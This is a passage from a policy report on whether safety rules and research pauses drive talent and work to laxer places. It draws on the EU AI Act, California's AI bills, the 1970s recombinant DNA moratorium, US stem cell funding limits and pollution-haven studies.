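To isolate the AI Act's effect, researchers could compare departures from the EU with departures from Britain and Switzerland, where salaries and funding also differ from America's but the Act is not domestic law. If departures from the EU rose faster than from the other two after August 2025, the Act would be a plausible cause. There seems to be no such study yet, nor any reliable count of founders or researchers who left because of the Act.

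The available hiring data don't suggest an exodus from Europe, since Paris-based Mistral was one of the two biggest gainers in Zeki's figures for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The strictness of a jurisdiction's rules is also a poor guide to how careful its labs are. A researcher who left Mistral for Anthropic in San Francisco would move to a place with looser rules but, by the Future of Life Institute's grades, a more careful company.

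### How readily top scientists move

Research on taxes gives some idea of how easily a policy can drive talented people away. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), used American patents from 1976 to 2010 to follow "star" scientists, those in the top 5% by number of patents. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the flow of stars to the first state eventually rose by about 1.8%.

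That is a large response, but it applies to the small number of people who move in a given year. If 6% of a state's star scientists leave each year, a 1% fall in their after-tax income relative to other states would raise that share only to about 6.1%. A 5% fall would raise it to about 6.5%, though the extra departures would add up if the difference lasted for years.

Moving between countries is harder, especially for people living in their home country. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva studied the top 1% of inventors in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016). If a country let these inventors keep 10% more of each additional dollar they earned, the number of foreign ones working there rose by about 10%, but the number of domestic ones rose by only 0.3%. Inventors at multinational companies responded more strongly to taxes, but less so in countries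 where their employer did much of its research.

Frontier labs employ many foreign researchers, who may be more willing to leave than these domestic inventors were. But the labs do much of their research in California, which should encourage people to stay. A tax directly reduces a scientist's income, whereas an AI safety law mostly imposes costs on the employer. Some researchers might even prefer to work under clear rules, a possibility that Britain's licensing of embryo research also raises.

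### California's safety bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could also have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense because it would have covered any company that did business in the state, wherever the company was based.

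Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest models without considering whether companies used them in risky settings, and he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Because the bill never took effect, OpenAI's prediction remains untested.

A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Large frontier developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the law does not require outside audits or the ability to shut models down. Anthropic supported the law. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies that had signed the EU's code of practice as compliant, which suggests that OpenAI, though based in California, already expected to follow European rules.

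No frontier lab appears to have left California because of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta in Silicon Valley. The closest case is xAI, which became part of Texas-based SpaceX in February 2026. But Elon Musk announced SpaceX's move from California in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53, and blamed a state law about transgender pupils. He had also publicly supported SB 1047.

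The cost of SB 53 is probably too small to make many people leave California. Suppose it costs a lab with 2,500 employees $10 million a year, and the lab takes all of this out of their pay. Each employee would lose $4,000, or 0.8% of a $500,000 salary. If 150 of them normally left the state each year, Moretti and Wilson's estimate implies that about two more would leave.

A law with the audits and liability of the vetoed SB 1047 could cost labs far more than SB 53, so their response to SB 53 doesn't show how they would have reacted to SB 1047. Labs would also have fewer places to move to avoid regulation now than in 2024. New York's governor signed a transparency law similar to SB 53 in December 2025, and a lab that moved to Texas would still have to follow the EU's rules to sell its models in Europe.

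## The limits on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Bacteria that receive it copy it as they multiply, and some can use it to make a useful protein, such as human insulin. In the early 1970s, the scientists who developed the technique feared it might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance, and they limited their own work. One laboratory stopped alone, and nearly all the others joined it three years later, which allows a rare comparison between unilateral and collective restraint.

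### One laboratory stops, then the rest

In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment that autumn. The next year, his student Janet Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA and built molecules that could in theory have multiplied in bacteria. She destroyed them because of the possible hazard.

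Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, then took the lead. In March 1973, they joined two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, and got bacteria to copy the result. Later that year, they did the same with frog DNA, working with another of Berg's students, John Morrow, who had not told Berg about the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) concludes that Berg's decision to stop had inadvertently given them the opportunity.

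Because Berg paused alone, his group lost its technical lead in less than two years, as the displacement argument predicts. But Boyer and Cohen were doing different work, not just the same work with less care. Mertz's molecules could have produced new cancer viruses as well as altered bacteria, while Boyer and Cohen's could produce only altered bacteria, although their use of antibiotic resistance genes raised a separate worry. Berg also kept the scientific credit, winning a Nobel Prize in 1980, while Boyer and Cohen never won one.

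Boyer described the plasmid experiment at a conference in June 1973, and alarmed colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or other viruses. Cohen was among the 11 signers.

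The moratorium was to last until scientists understood the hazards better, and the signatories called for an international meeting early in 1975. About 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries met that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep deferring some experiments. Only four or five people voted against the agreement, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, adopted it as interim rules for government-funded laboratories.

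### Why the moratorium held

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Neither Fredrickson nor Yi reports a breach by a private or foreign laboratory. But nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach could have gone unnoticed. The Soviet Union, which sent five scientists to Asilomar, was running a covert biological weapons programme at the time.

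Several things made the moratorium unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and Boyer and Cohen, who were best placed to exploit a rival's pause, had signed the letter. Boyer's laboratory was also a major source of the enzyme that made the technique simple. NIH paid for much of the American research and some of the European, so a scientist who ignored the moratorium had reason to fear losing the next grant. Scientists also earn credit by publishing first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have meant admitting to it.

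Researchers also gave up little. The letter covered only two types of experiment, and Asilomar followed just seven months later. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, counts the moratorium as lasting two years, until the NIH guidelines of June 1976, and notes that methods for reading DNA and making it chemically advanced considerably in that time. Researchers therefore had other exciting work to do, as Irving recommends for a paused AI lab. Companies had little reason to break the moratorium because the industry barely existed. Boyer founded Genentech, the first firm to focus on recombinant DNA, only in April 1976.

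The most important difference between these limits and Berg's lone pause was probably that the limits covered more researchers. Similarly, modelled carbon leakage falls when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. But Berg's pause was also open-ended, so we can't attribute the whole difference in outcomes to coverage.

### The race to make insulin

The NIH guidelines of 1976 replaced the interim rules with four levels of physical containment, ranging from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory. Scientists needed P4 to work with genes from human cells. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied to researchers with NIH funding but not to private companies. Moving to Western Europe offered only limited relief because,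 according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, scientific bodies there were asking countries to adopt either the NIH guidelines or Britain's.

Diabetics then depended on insulin from animals, and three teams hoped to make the human hormone in bacteria. The teams at Harvard and UCSF worked with natural genes. They collected the RNA from which cells make insulin and copied it back into DNA. Genentech, the third team, hired chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles to build the gene from its chemical components. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, because the main fear was that unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA would slip into bacteria along with a natural gene.

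| Team | Gene | Where it worked on human insulin | Result in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard (Walter Gilbert) | Natural | Porton Down, a military research centre in England | Failed because rat DNA had contaminated its samples |
| UCSF (William Rutter and Howard Goodman) | Natural | A facility in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly | Failed, partly because of contamination during travel |
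| Genentech and City of Hope | Synthetic | A leased warehouse in South San Francisco, and City of Hope | Made human insulin on August 24 |

Harvard's researchers went to Porton Down, which was far more secure than an ordinary university laboratory. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalled that staff could sterilize the entire laboratory if an alarm went off. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) nevertheless attributed the trip to Britain's "less stringent regulations". France is a better example of a place that offered researchers looser rules, since its containment requirements were slightly less strict, but Axel Ullrich, the UCSF researcher who went there, produced nothing.

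The displacement rate for human insulin was close to 1, in the sense that Genentech soon did what the rules had made so difficult for Harvard and UCSF. But Genentech's synthetic gene avoided the hazard that most worried the people who wrote the guidelines. In the break-even rule, *r*₂ was probably lower than *r*₁, so restraint would have reduced total risk even if all the work had moved. Fredrickson noted that none of the feared hazards had appeared some 15 years later, which suggests that the original risk was small, and so was any reduction in it.

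The rules handicapped Gilbert. His group could have contaminated its samples anywhere, but at home it could have started again with clean material. At Porton Down it had one month, and it discovered the contamination too late to save the experiment. Stern thinks that if the trip had succeeded, Harvard might have made insulin at about the same time as Genentech.

Genentech's method probably mattered more, at least commercially. Keiichi Itakura, the chemist at City of Hope, had cut the time to make a gene from years to weeks. By August 1977, the team had used a synthetic gene to produce somatostatin, a human hormone simpler than insulin. When the two universities turned seriously to human insulin the following summer, Genentech had almost finished. It had also worked out how to separate the insulin from the bacterial protein attached to it. Gilbert had no reliable way to harvest insulin and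 had not designed his system for high yields. Stern attributes much of this advantage to Genentech's focus. A university laboratory also had to train students and answer scientific questions, and natural genes were more useful for both.

But the rules also influenced Genentech's choice of method. Yi reports that Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and that Arthur Riggs, Itakura's partner at City of Hope, said the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The guidelines may therefore have pushed Genentech towards the faster route. Riggs and Itakura were interested in synthetic genes anyway, though, since they had unsuccessfully asked NIH to fund the somatostatin project. Without the rules, Gilbert might have matched Genentech's scientific result, but Genentech would probably still have been first with a product.

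Genentech also gained Ullrich and a colleague, Peter Seeburg, who left Goodman's laboratory. The safety rules were only one source of friction, as Ullrich had also fallen out with Goodman over scientific credit, patents and support for his work.

That friction came from the one clear breach in the race. In January 1977, Ullrich began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. He may have misunderstood the distinction. According to Stern, Rutter halted the work when he learned of the violation, but Yi writes that the team continued to study the clones before destroying them. NIH certified another plasmid about two months after the work stopped. The team then repeated the experiment and published the results without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* revealed the breach later that year.

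A publicly funded laboratory at an American university broke the rules. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Scientists had accepted a seven-month halt to two types of experiment more readily than they accepted years of detailed rules, especially once a valuable drug was at stake.

### Researchers who left Cambridge

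Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went further than NIH. When Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in 1976, some of its biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who often quarrelled with the university, called public hearings. In July, the City Council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported.

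The city then asked a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders, to judge the danger. In January 1977 the board recommended that research proceed under rules stricter than NIH's. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), its members wrote that concern that "qualified researchers would leave" had never been an issue in their deliberations. The ordinance that followed banned P4 work and set up a city biohazards committee. It also required safety training for laboratory workers and gave technicians a place on the committees that reviewed experiments.

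At least one important researcher left Harvard. Tom Maniatis had just become an assistant professor there when Cambridge's moratorium began, and he never moved into his laboratory. He went to Cold Spring Harbor, whose director, James Watson, offered him laboratory space, according to Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis*. In 1977, he accepted a job at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Cambridge had lifted its moratorium by then, but Harvard still had no containment laboratory and Caltech did, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Following a Different Track*. At Caltech, Maniatis and his colleagues built a library of human DNA and became the first to clone human genes, as the Rita Allen Foundation describes.

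Harvard lost this work for about four years, until Maniatis returned in 1980. But he had moved to a university with better containment, so his departure doesn't show talent going to a less careful rival. Another Harvard group, Gilbert's, spent a year in a P3 laboratory at nearby MIT while Harvard finished its own, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978).

### Companies that moved in

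Biotechnology companies could choose their location more freely than universities could, and some in California avoided cities where they expected trouble. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the firm chose South San Francisco because it feared further demands for regulation elsewhere, and mentioned protesters in Berkeley chanting "we shall not be cloned". Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed rules of its own, Cetus stayed and hoped the city would not enforce them.

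In Massachusetts, companies moved to where the rules were stricter. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, unexpectedly made the city friendly to business and anchored the industry there. The best evidence comes from the internal papers of Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one investor warned about Cambridge's biohazards committee and suggested neighbouring cities. Biogen's American scientific advisers replied that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance for the performance of the lab". The vice president for finance acknowledged that Cambridge's rules were stricter than elsewhere, but he had found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden were uneasy about the work, whereas in Cambridge the battle "has been fought".

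Biogen then helped the city revise the ordinance to cover manufacturing. It accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees but objected to an annual review of its permit, because that would have let the city shut down a plant that had cost millions of dollars. The council replaced the review with an annual inspection and passed the new ordinance 8–1 in April 1981.

Genetics Institute, a company that Maniatis co-founded, tried Somerville and Boston before Cambridge. Somerville, next to Cambridge, had no rules on recombinant DNA. When the company proposed a laboratory there, about 200 residents came to discuss it, and the city refused a permit and considered banning the research. The company then opened in Boston, where residents also protested and the city wrote new rules. The Boston site had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

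Both companies searched such a small area because of its universities. The founders of Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. The companies chose Cambridge over its neighbours, which were almost as close to the same scientists, partly because its rules were settled. The ordinance alone would have attracted few companies, since Ann Arbor, Michigan, had tried to regulate the research even earlier and did not become a biotechnology centre on the same scale. The San Francisco Bay Area also built a large industry while its companies avoided towns with strict rules.

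Cambridge had other attractions. It had cleared a large site for a NASA headquarters that was never built, and it badly needed jobs and tax revenue. Before a vote on Genetics Institute's new laboratory, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there.

Regulatory certainty became more valuable as companies grew. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to convert to other uses, so banks and landlords asked the city for proof that it had approved a company. A clause in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) would keep the NIH guidelines in force in Cambridge even if NIH abolished them. The state's biotechnology trade group urged other towns to pass similar laws, and by 2024 about 90 communities around Boston had their own rules.

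These companies preferred known rules to the risk that a town would introduce some after they had started building, but they did not necessarily want strict ones. In a 1990 survey, two thirds of biotechnology firms still worried that local regulation would be an obstacle. NIH had also begun to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, before Biogen arrived, so the companies probably faced a much lighter burden than the one Harvard's biologists had complained about in 1977.

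## US limits on stem cell research after 2001

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cells that scientists had already obtained. His reason was moral, because obtaining new cells meant destroying human embryos. Privately funded work stayed legal. The rule was therefore not safety-motivated restraint, but it shows what happens when a major funder withdraws from a promising field while others are willing to pay. Researchers could also compare the field with similar ones that the rule did not affect, which is rarely possible in AI. Much of the work continued in the United States with other funding, and there is little sign that many scientists left.

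### What the rule covered

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos about a week old and can develop into nearly any tissue in the body. They can keep dividing in the laboratory, so the cells from one embryo can form a "line" that many scientists share. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), federal money could pay for work on the 60 or so lines that already existed, but not for creating or using new ones. Bush (2001) said that "even the most noble ends do not justify any means" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

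President Bush's 2001 rule allowed the first federal grants for research on embryonic stem cell lines, but excluded all lines created later. Congress had barred federal money for destroying embryos since the mid-1990s. In 2000, the Clinton administration offered to fund work on lines created with private money, but it left office before making any grants. Scientists soon found Bush's rule too narrow. By October 2006, only 21 lines had approval, according to Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, and all of them had grown on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in medicine. Laboratories that took federal money and also used newer lines had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

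Because the motive was moral, displacement matters less to whether the rule succeeded. If the aim was to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, the rule achieved it even if private donors paid for just as much destruction. For someone who wants fewer embryos destroyed, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are equal, and the rule does some good as long as *d* is below 1. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance could likewise argue that it achieved its aim of not taking part, whatever its rivals do.

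### Job offers and moves

In autumn 2005, Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed stem cell scientists at American universities and nonprofit institutes. He contacted 1,033 and received 365 usable replies. A few months later, he asked biomedical researchers in less controversial fields similar questions and received 1,029 usable replies.

Among scientists who ran their own laboratories, 34% of those in stem cell research thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. The stem cell scientists were 1.6 times as likely to have received a job offer in the previous year and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to a letter by Levine quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006).

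The figure for foreign offers is weak evidence of an exodus. BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* quotes Levine's warning that there were "too few international offers" for firm conclusions, and points out that scientists who receive offers don't necessarily move. The survey also has no figures from before 2001, and a fashionable new field might have attracted more offers even without the federal limits. Levine found that stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after he allowed for differences between fields and states. This suggests that state laws mattered, but it can't show the effect of the federal rule, which applied in every state.

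*Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences* (Verginer and Riccaboni, 2021) tracked scientists' actual moves using the addresses they gave on their papers between 1998 and 2008. Among researchers on human embryonic stem cells who moved to another city, the share going abroad jumped in 2003 and soon fell back. Even at its peak, it was not significantly higher than among other life scientists. Because few people were involved, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a mass departure.

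### Lost and recovered research

Scientists can stay in the country and still do less stem cell research. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured this by comparing how many American and foreign papers cited 16 early studies of human embryonic stem cells before and after the 2001 limits. To allow for the general growth of science outside the United States, they did the same for 51 early studies of RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became a major research topic at about the same time.

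| Period | US follow-on research, relative to other countries |
|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% |
| 2002–2003 | −59% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% |
| 2007 alone | No statistically significant gap |

The decline began too early for the August rule to explain all of it. A paper typically appears six months to a year after the project starts, so most of the decline in 2001 probably came from uncertainty after the 2000 election about what Bush would decide.

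The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Interviews suggested that the richest universities found private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists could also continue by working with foreign partners. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers with only American authors fell much further. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists at poorer institutions may have relied more on foreign partners, though they did not test this.

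Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect of the limits. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference. But Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, found a clear shortfall up to 2006; the American share was 36% in stem cells and 47% in RNA interference.

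The two studies nearly agree about stem cells and disagree mainly about the comparison field, RNA interference. Levine counted papers that cited the first RNA interference study and assigned each to one country. Vakili and colleagues counted papers on RNA interference, credited every country involved, and included four more years, when other countries were publishing more. The extra years also gave American stem cell research time to recover. The rule, or the uncertainty around it, probably held that research back for several years but not permanently.

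Even Levine's larger gap doesn't show how much work moved abroad, for the same reason that the figures on European start-ups didn't. Americans wrote 36 of every 100 stem cell papers, and foreigners wrote 64. If foreigners would have written those 64 anyway, an American share of 47% would have meant about 57 American papers, so 21 papers were lost and *d* is 0. If foreigners instead took over work that Americans would have done, the total would still have been 100, with 47 American papers, so 11 papers moved and *d* is 1.

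Some research probably did move abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said that American reluctance had given their countries an opening. They also cite evidence that Americans did relatively less work on creating new cell lines, the research the rule targeted most directly, while scientists in permissive countries did relatively more. Almost 30% of American papers on these cells had a foreign co-author. The American authors chose partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields.

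### Roger Pedersen's move to England

Roger Pedersen, the usual example of a scientist driven abroad by Bush's rule, had decided to leave the University of California, San Francisco, before Bush announced it, according to Vaughan (2012). He moved to the University of Cambridge in England in September 2001.

Pedersen had been the first American to apply for federal money under Clinton's guidelines. On April 12, 2001, NIH telephoned to tell him it had suspended his application (Manier 2007, *A refreshing change of climate*). He also had to stop some privately funded work on campus that month. Because NIH helped pay the university's overheads, nobody was sure whether embryo research was allowed there, even with private money.

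His remaining money came from a state grant that matched a contribution from Geron, a biotechnology company. He feared Geron might lose interest, and compared his position to that of his father's sawmill, which closed when its main customer went out of business. He already had an invitation from Cambridge. He told reporters he wanted to continue "with public support", according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001).

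He took a pay cut of about 50%, which few of his colleagues could have afforded. Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* reported that Britain's Medical Research Council gave him £1 million to build a team. He also helped organise what became Cambridge's Stem Cell Institute. But not many Americans followed him. By 2007, he was recruiting what Manier called a "brain trickle", often in competition with Harvard and California.

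Pedersen thought the larger loss was an "invisible brain drain" of young researchers who had told him they chose a less controversial field. Their lost work does not add to the displacement rate, and it would not appear in a study of scientists who moved.

### Did British rules attract researchers?

Britain was stricter than the United States in one respect. Under a 1990 law, anyone who wants to use human embryos in research needs a licence for that project from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, whether the funding is public or private. Scientists may not grow an embryo for more than 14 days. A privately funded American researcher needed no national licence and had to obey only state laws. Pedersen moved to the country with closer oversight, which is consistent with the idea that strict but settled rules can attract researchers, as they may have attracted companies to Cambridge,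 Massachusetts.

A simpler explanation is that Britain allowed more research with public money and paid for it. Parliament had recently permitted embryo research aimed at treating serious diseases, and British scientists could create new lines, including from cloned embryos. An editorial in Times Higher Education reported that Pedersen cited both the money available and Britain's "mature attitude to research".

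The comparison between countries doesn't separate the two explanations well. Levine found that Britain, Israel, Singapore and Australia all produced more stem cell research than their record in other fields would predict. Countries that did so generally allowed the creation of new lines and funded the research. Countries that produced less than expected had often been through long, uncertain debates, even if they later allowed the work. This pattern and the confusion on Pedersen's campus give some support to the case for settled rules. But The Scientist's *Policies stymie stem cell progress* quotes critics who thought the study left out too much, including how many researchers each country had.

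A clear rule doesn't help much if it forbids the work. Germany barred its scientists from creating new embryonic stem cell lines, and by Vakili and colleagues' count it contributed 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 8% of those on other stem cells. Britain contributed 8% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 6% of the others, a much smaller relative advantage than that of Israel or Singapore, which each contributed about 4% and 1%. These figures count papers, so they can't show how many scientists moved to Britain, let alone how many moved because of its licensing system.

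### California's $3 billion

California provides a better test because it offered a lot of money while its programme was still in legal doubt. In November 2004, 59% of voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. That was about $300 million a year, compared with the roughly $24 million the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Opponents challenged the measure in court, which delayed the first grants until April 2006.

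Scientists were interested in California long before the lawsuits ended. In the 2005 survey, 34% of the job offers reported by stem cell scientists came from California, compared with 11% of the offers reported by scientists in other fields. Verginer and Riccaboni estimate that the chance that a human embryonic stem cell researcher moving to a new city would choose California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006. It then fell back to about 7%, the average for life scientists, perhaps because the people most willing to move had already done so.

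Some of these researchers came from places with few obstacles to their work. The California State Controller's Office's *Migration of Stem Cell Researchers to California* (2008) lists recruits from Harvard, which had its own private money, and Martin Pera from Monash University in Australia, where scientists had been free to create stem cell lines from leftover embryos since 2002. These recruits seem to have moved more for California's money than to escape restrictions. Critics quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* thought California would have led the field even without Proposition 71, and the state's large biotechnology industry makes that plausible.

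State money probably helped to sustain the American recovery, but it can't have started it, because the recovery began in 2004, before any state had awarded a grant. Vakili and colleagues found that publication trends were similar in states with and without such funding until about 2007. After that, publications rose sharply in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California ended up with 30% of American publications. The federal rule therefore helped to concentrate the research in a few states, without sending most of it abroad.

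### A birth in Mexico

Britain and California gained researchers by offering money and permission. Mexico was closer to a regulatory haven in 2015, when a team from a New York fertility clinic used it to avoid American rules. The team's patient carried a mutation that causes a fatal childhood disease. The mutation was in her mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. In the United States, the team would have needed permission from the drug regulator, which had not approved the technique for patients. The team instead transferred the embryo to the mother's womb in Mexico, which had no law written for the technique, and she gave birth to a boy in April 2016. Congress had closed the American route in December 2015 by barring the regulator from considering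 such applications.

Britain's Parliament had voted early in 2015 to allow the technique, but no clinic there had a licence to offer it when the team went to Mexico, where they didn't need one. For this one patient, the procedure was fully displaced to a country with weaker oversight, as the strong form of the claim predicts. But we can't tell from a single birth how many other families gave up or waited.

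The procedure could move easily because the doctors and the patient only had to travel, whereas Pedersen emigrated, giving up half his pay and leaving the university where he had built his laboratory. Research papers fell in between, since an American could stay at home and work with a partner abroad. AI customers can switch suppliers even more easily, so we expect them to respond to restraint sooner than researchers do.

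Researchers at a paused AI lab would have a stronger reason to leave than American stem cell scientists had. Harvard's scientists could replace federal money with donations and continue in a separate laboratory at the same university. An AI lab controls the computers and models as well as the salaries, so if it paused, its staff could continue the same work only by joining another company or starting one.

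## Pollution rules and the relocation of industry

Rich countries passed their first major environmental laws in the 1970s, and economists have argued since then about whether such laws push heavy industry elsewhere. Factories are much harder to move than researchers, but the data on them are far better than any available for AI, with decades of trade records and emissions reports from more than a thousand companies. Strict rules have moved some dirty production abroad, though usually much less than companies warned.

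### An effect and a hypothesis

In the early 1990s, the North American Free Trade Agreement put American and Canadian factories in direct competition with Mexican ones, which faced laxer environmental rules. Critics predicted more pollution in Mexico and fewer jobs in the other two countries. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, separates two ideas that people often confused in that debate. A pollution haven effect occurs when tighter rules cause a country to export fewer dirty goods or import more of them. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade will move dirty industries from strict countries to lax ones.

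The hypothesis can hold only if the effect is strong enough to determine where an industry locates, and a real effect may be too weak for that. Steel and chemical plants, for example, need a lot of capital, which costs more in poor countries. If strict rules add 1% to a steelmaker's costs and moving to a poor country would add 5%, the steelmaker stays, although it may lose a few orders to foreign competitors. Similarly, an AI lab that exercises restraint could lose some of its staff but keep the rest because of its pay, colleagues and computing power.

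Other influences on trade can also hide the effect of pollution rules. Between 1972 and 2001, American imports shifted towards cleaner goods, according to *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of the field. Arik Levinson, the economist who found this shift, argued that it does not contradict the pollution haven hypothesis. If strict American rules did push dirty production abroad, factors such as raw materials, skilled labour and transport costs probably outweighed their effect.

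### Why early studies found so little

Most early studies found no effect. A few even found that industries with high pollution-control costs were leading exporters. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, blamed these results on the usual measure of strictness, the share of an industry's value added spent on controlling pollution.

An industry's reported pollution costs depend on much more than the rules it faces. An industry with a natural advantage, such as cheap raw materials nearby, keeps its dirty plants at home, so it reports high pollution costs and strong exports, though the rules did not cause the exports. Foreign rules cause a similar problem. If Mexico tightens its rules, dirty plants are more likely to stay in the United States, so American pollution costs rise while imports fall.

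Average costs can also mislead because they exclude plants that have closed. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from dirty plants that spend 4% of their value added on pollution control, and half from clean plants that spend 1%, for an average of 2.5%. New rules double both figures, the dirty plants close, and imports replace their output. The remaining plants spend 2%, so the industry's measured costs have fallen while its imports have risen. A lab that surveyed its staff a year after a pause could similarly underestimate opposition to it, because those who objected most might already have left.

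Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 American industries from 1977 to 1986 and compared each one with itself over time, which removed the effect of any lasting advantages. They also needed something that changed the rules an industry faced but was unrelated to its own trade. American states set many of their own environmental rules, and industries cluster in particular states, so the researchers predicted each industry's compliance costs from the incomes of people in its home states and the pollution that other industries produced there.

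With this correction, a 1% rise in pollution costs was estimated to increase net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% without it. The simpler method had therefore understated the effect. But trade was growing very fast in those years, and for the average industry the effect of pollution costs on net imports equaled only about 10% of the growth in trade. Levinson later cautioned that the result shows imports rising where the gap in strictness was widening, which does not prove that pollution costs caused the rise.

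### Small effects, except where moving is easy

By 2017, hundreds more studies had appeared. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and investment in the short run, but that the losses are small and fall mostly on a few energy-intensive industries. In 2005, the average American factory spent about 0.4% of its revenue on complying with environmental rules, and factories in steel, paper and oil refining spent about 1%. When energy prices in one country rose by 10% relative to a trading partner's, imports from that partner rose by 0.2%. Transport costs, skilled workers and access to customers mattered far more.

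In *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, Karlsson (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a more complete model of trade among 31 countries between 1990 and 2006. Stricter policy reduced exports of dirty goods, but only in a limited group of industries.

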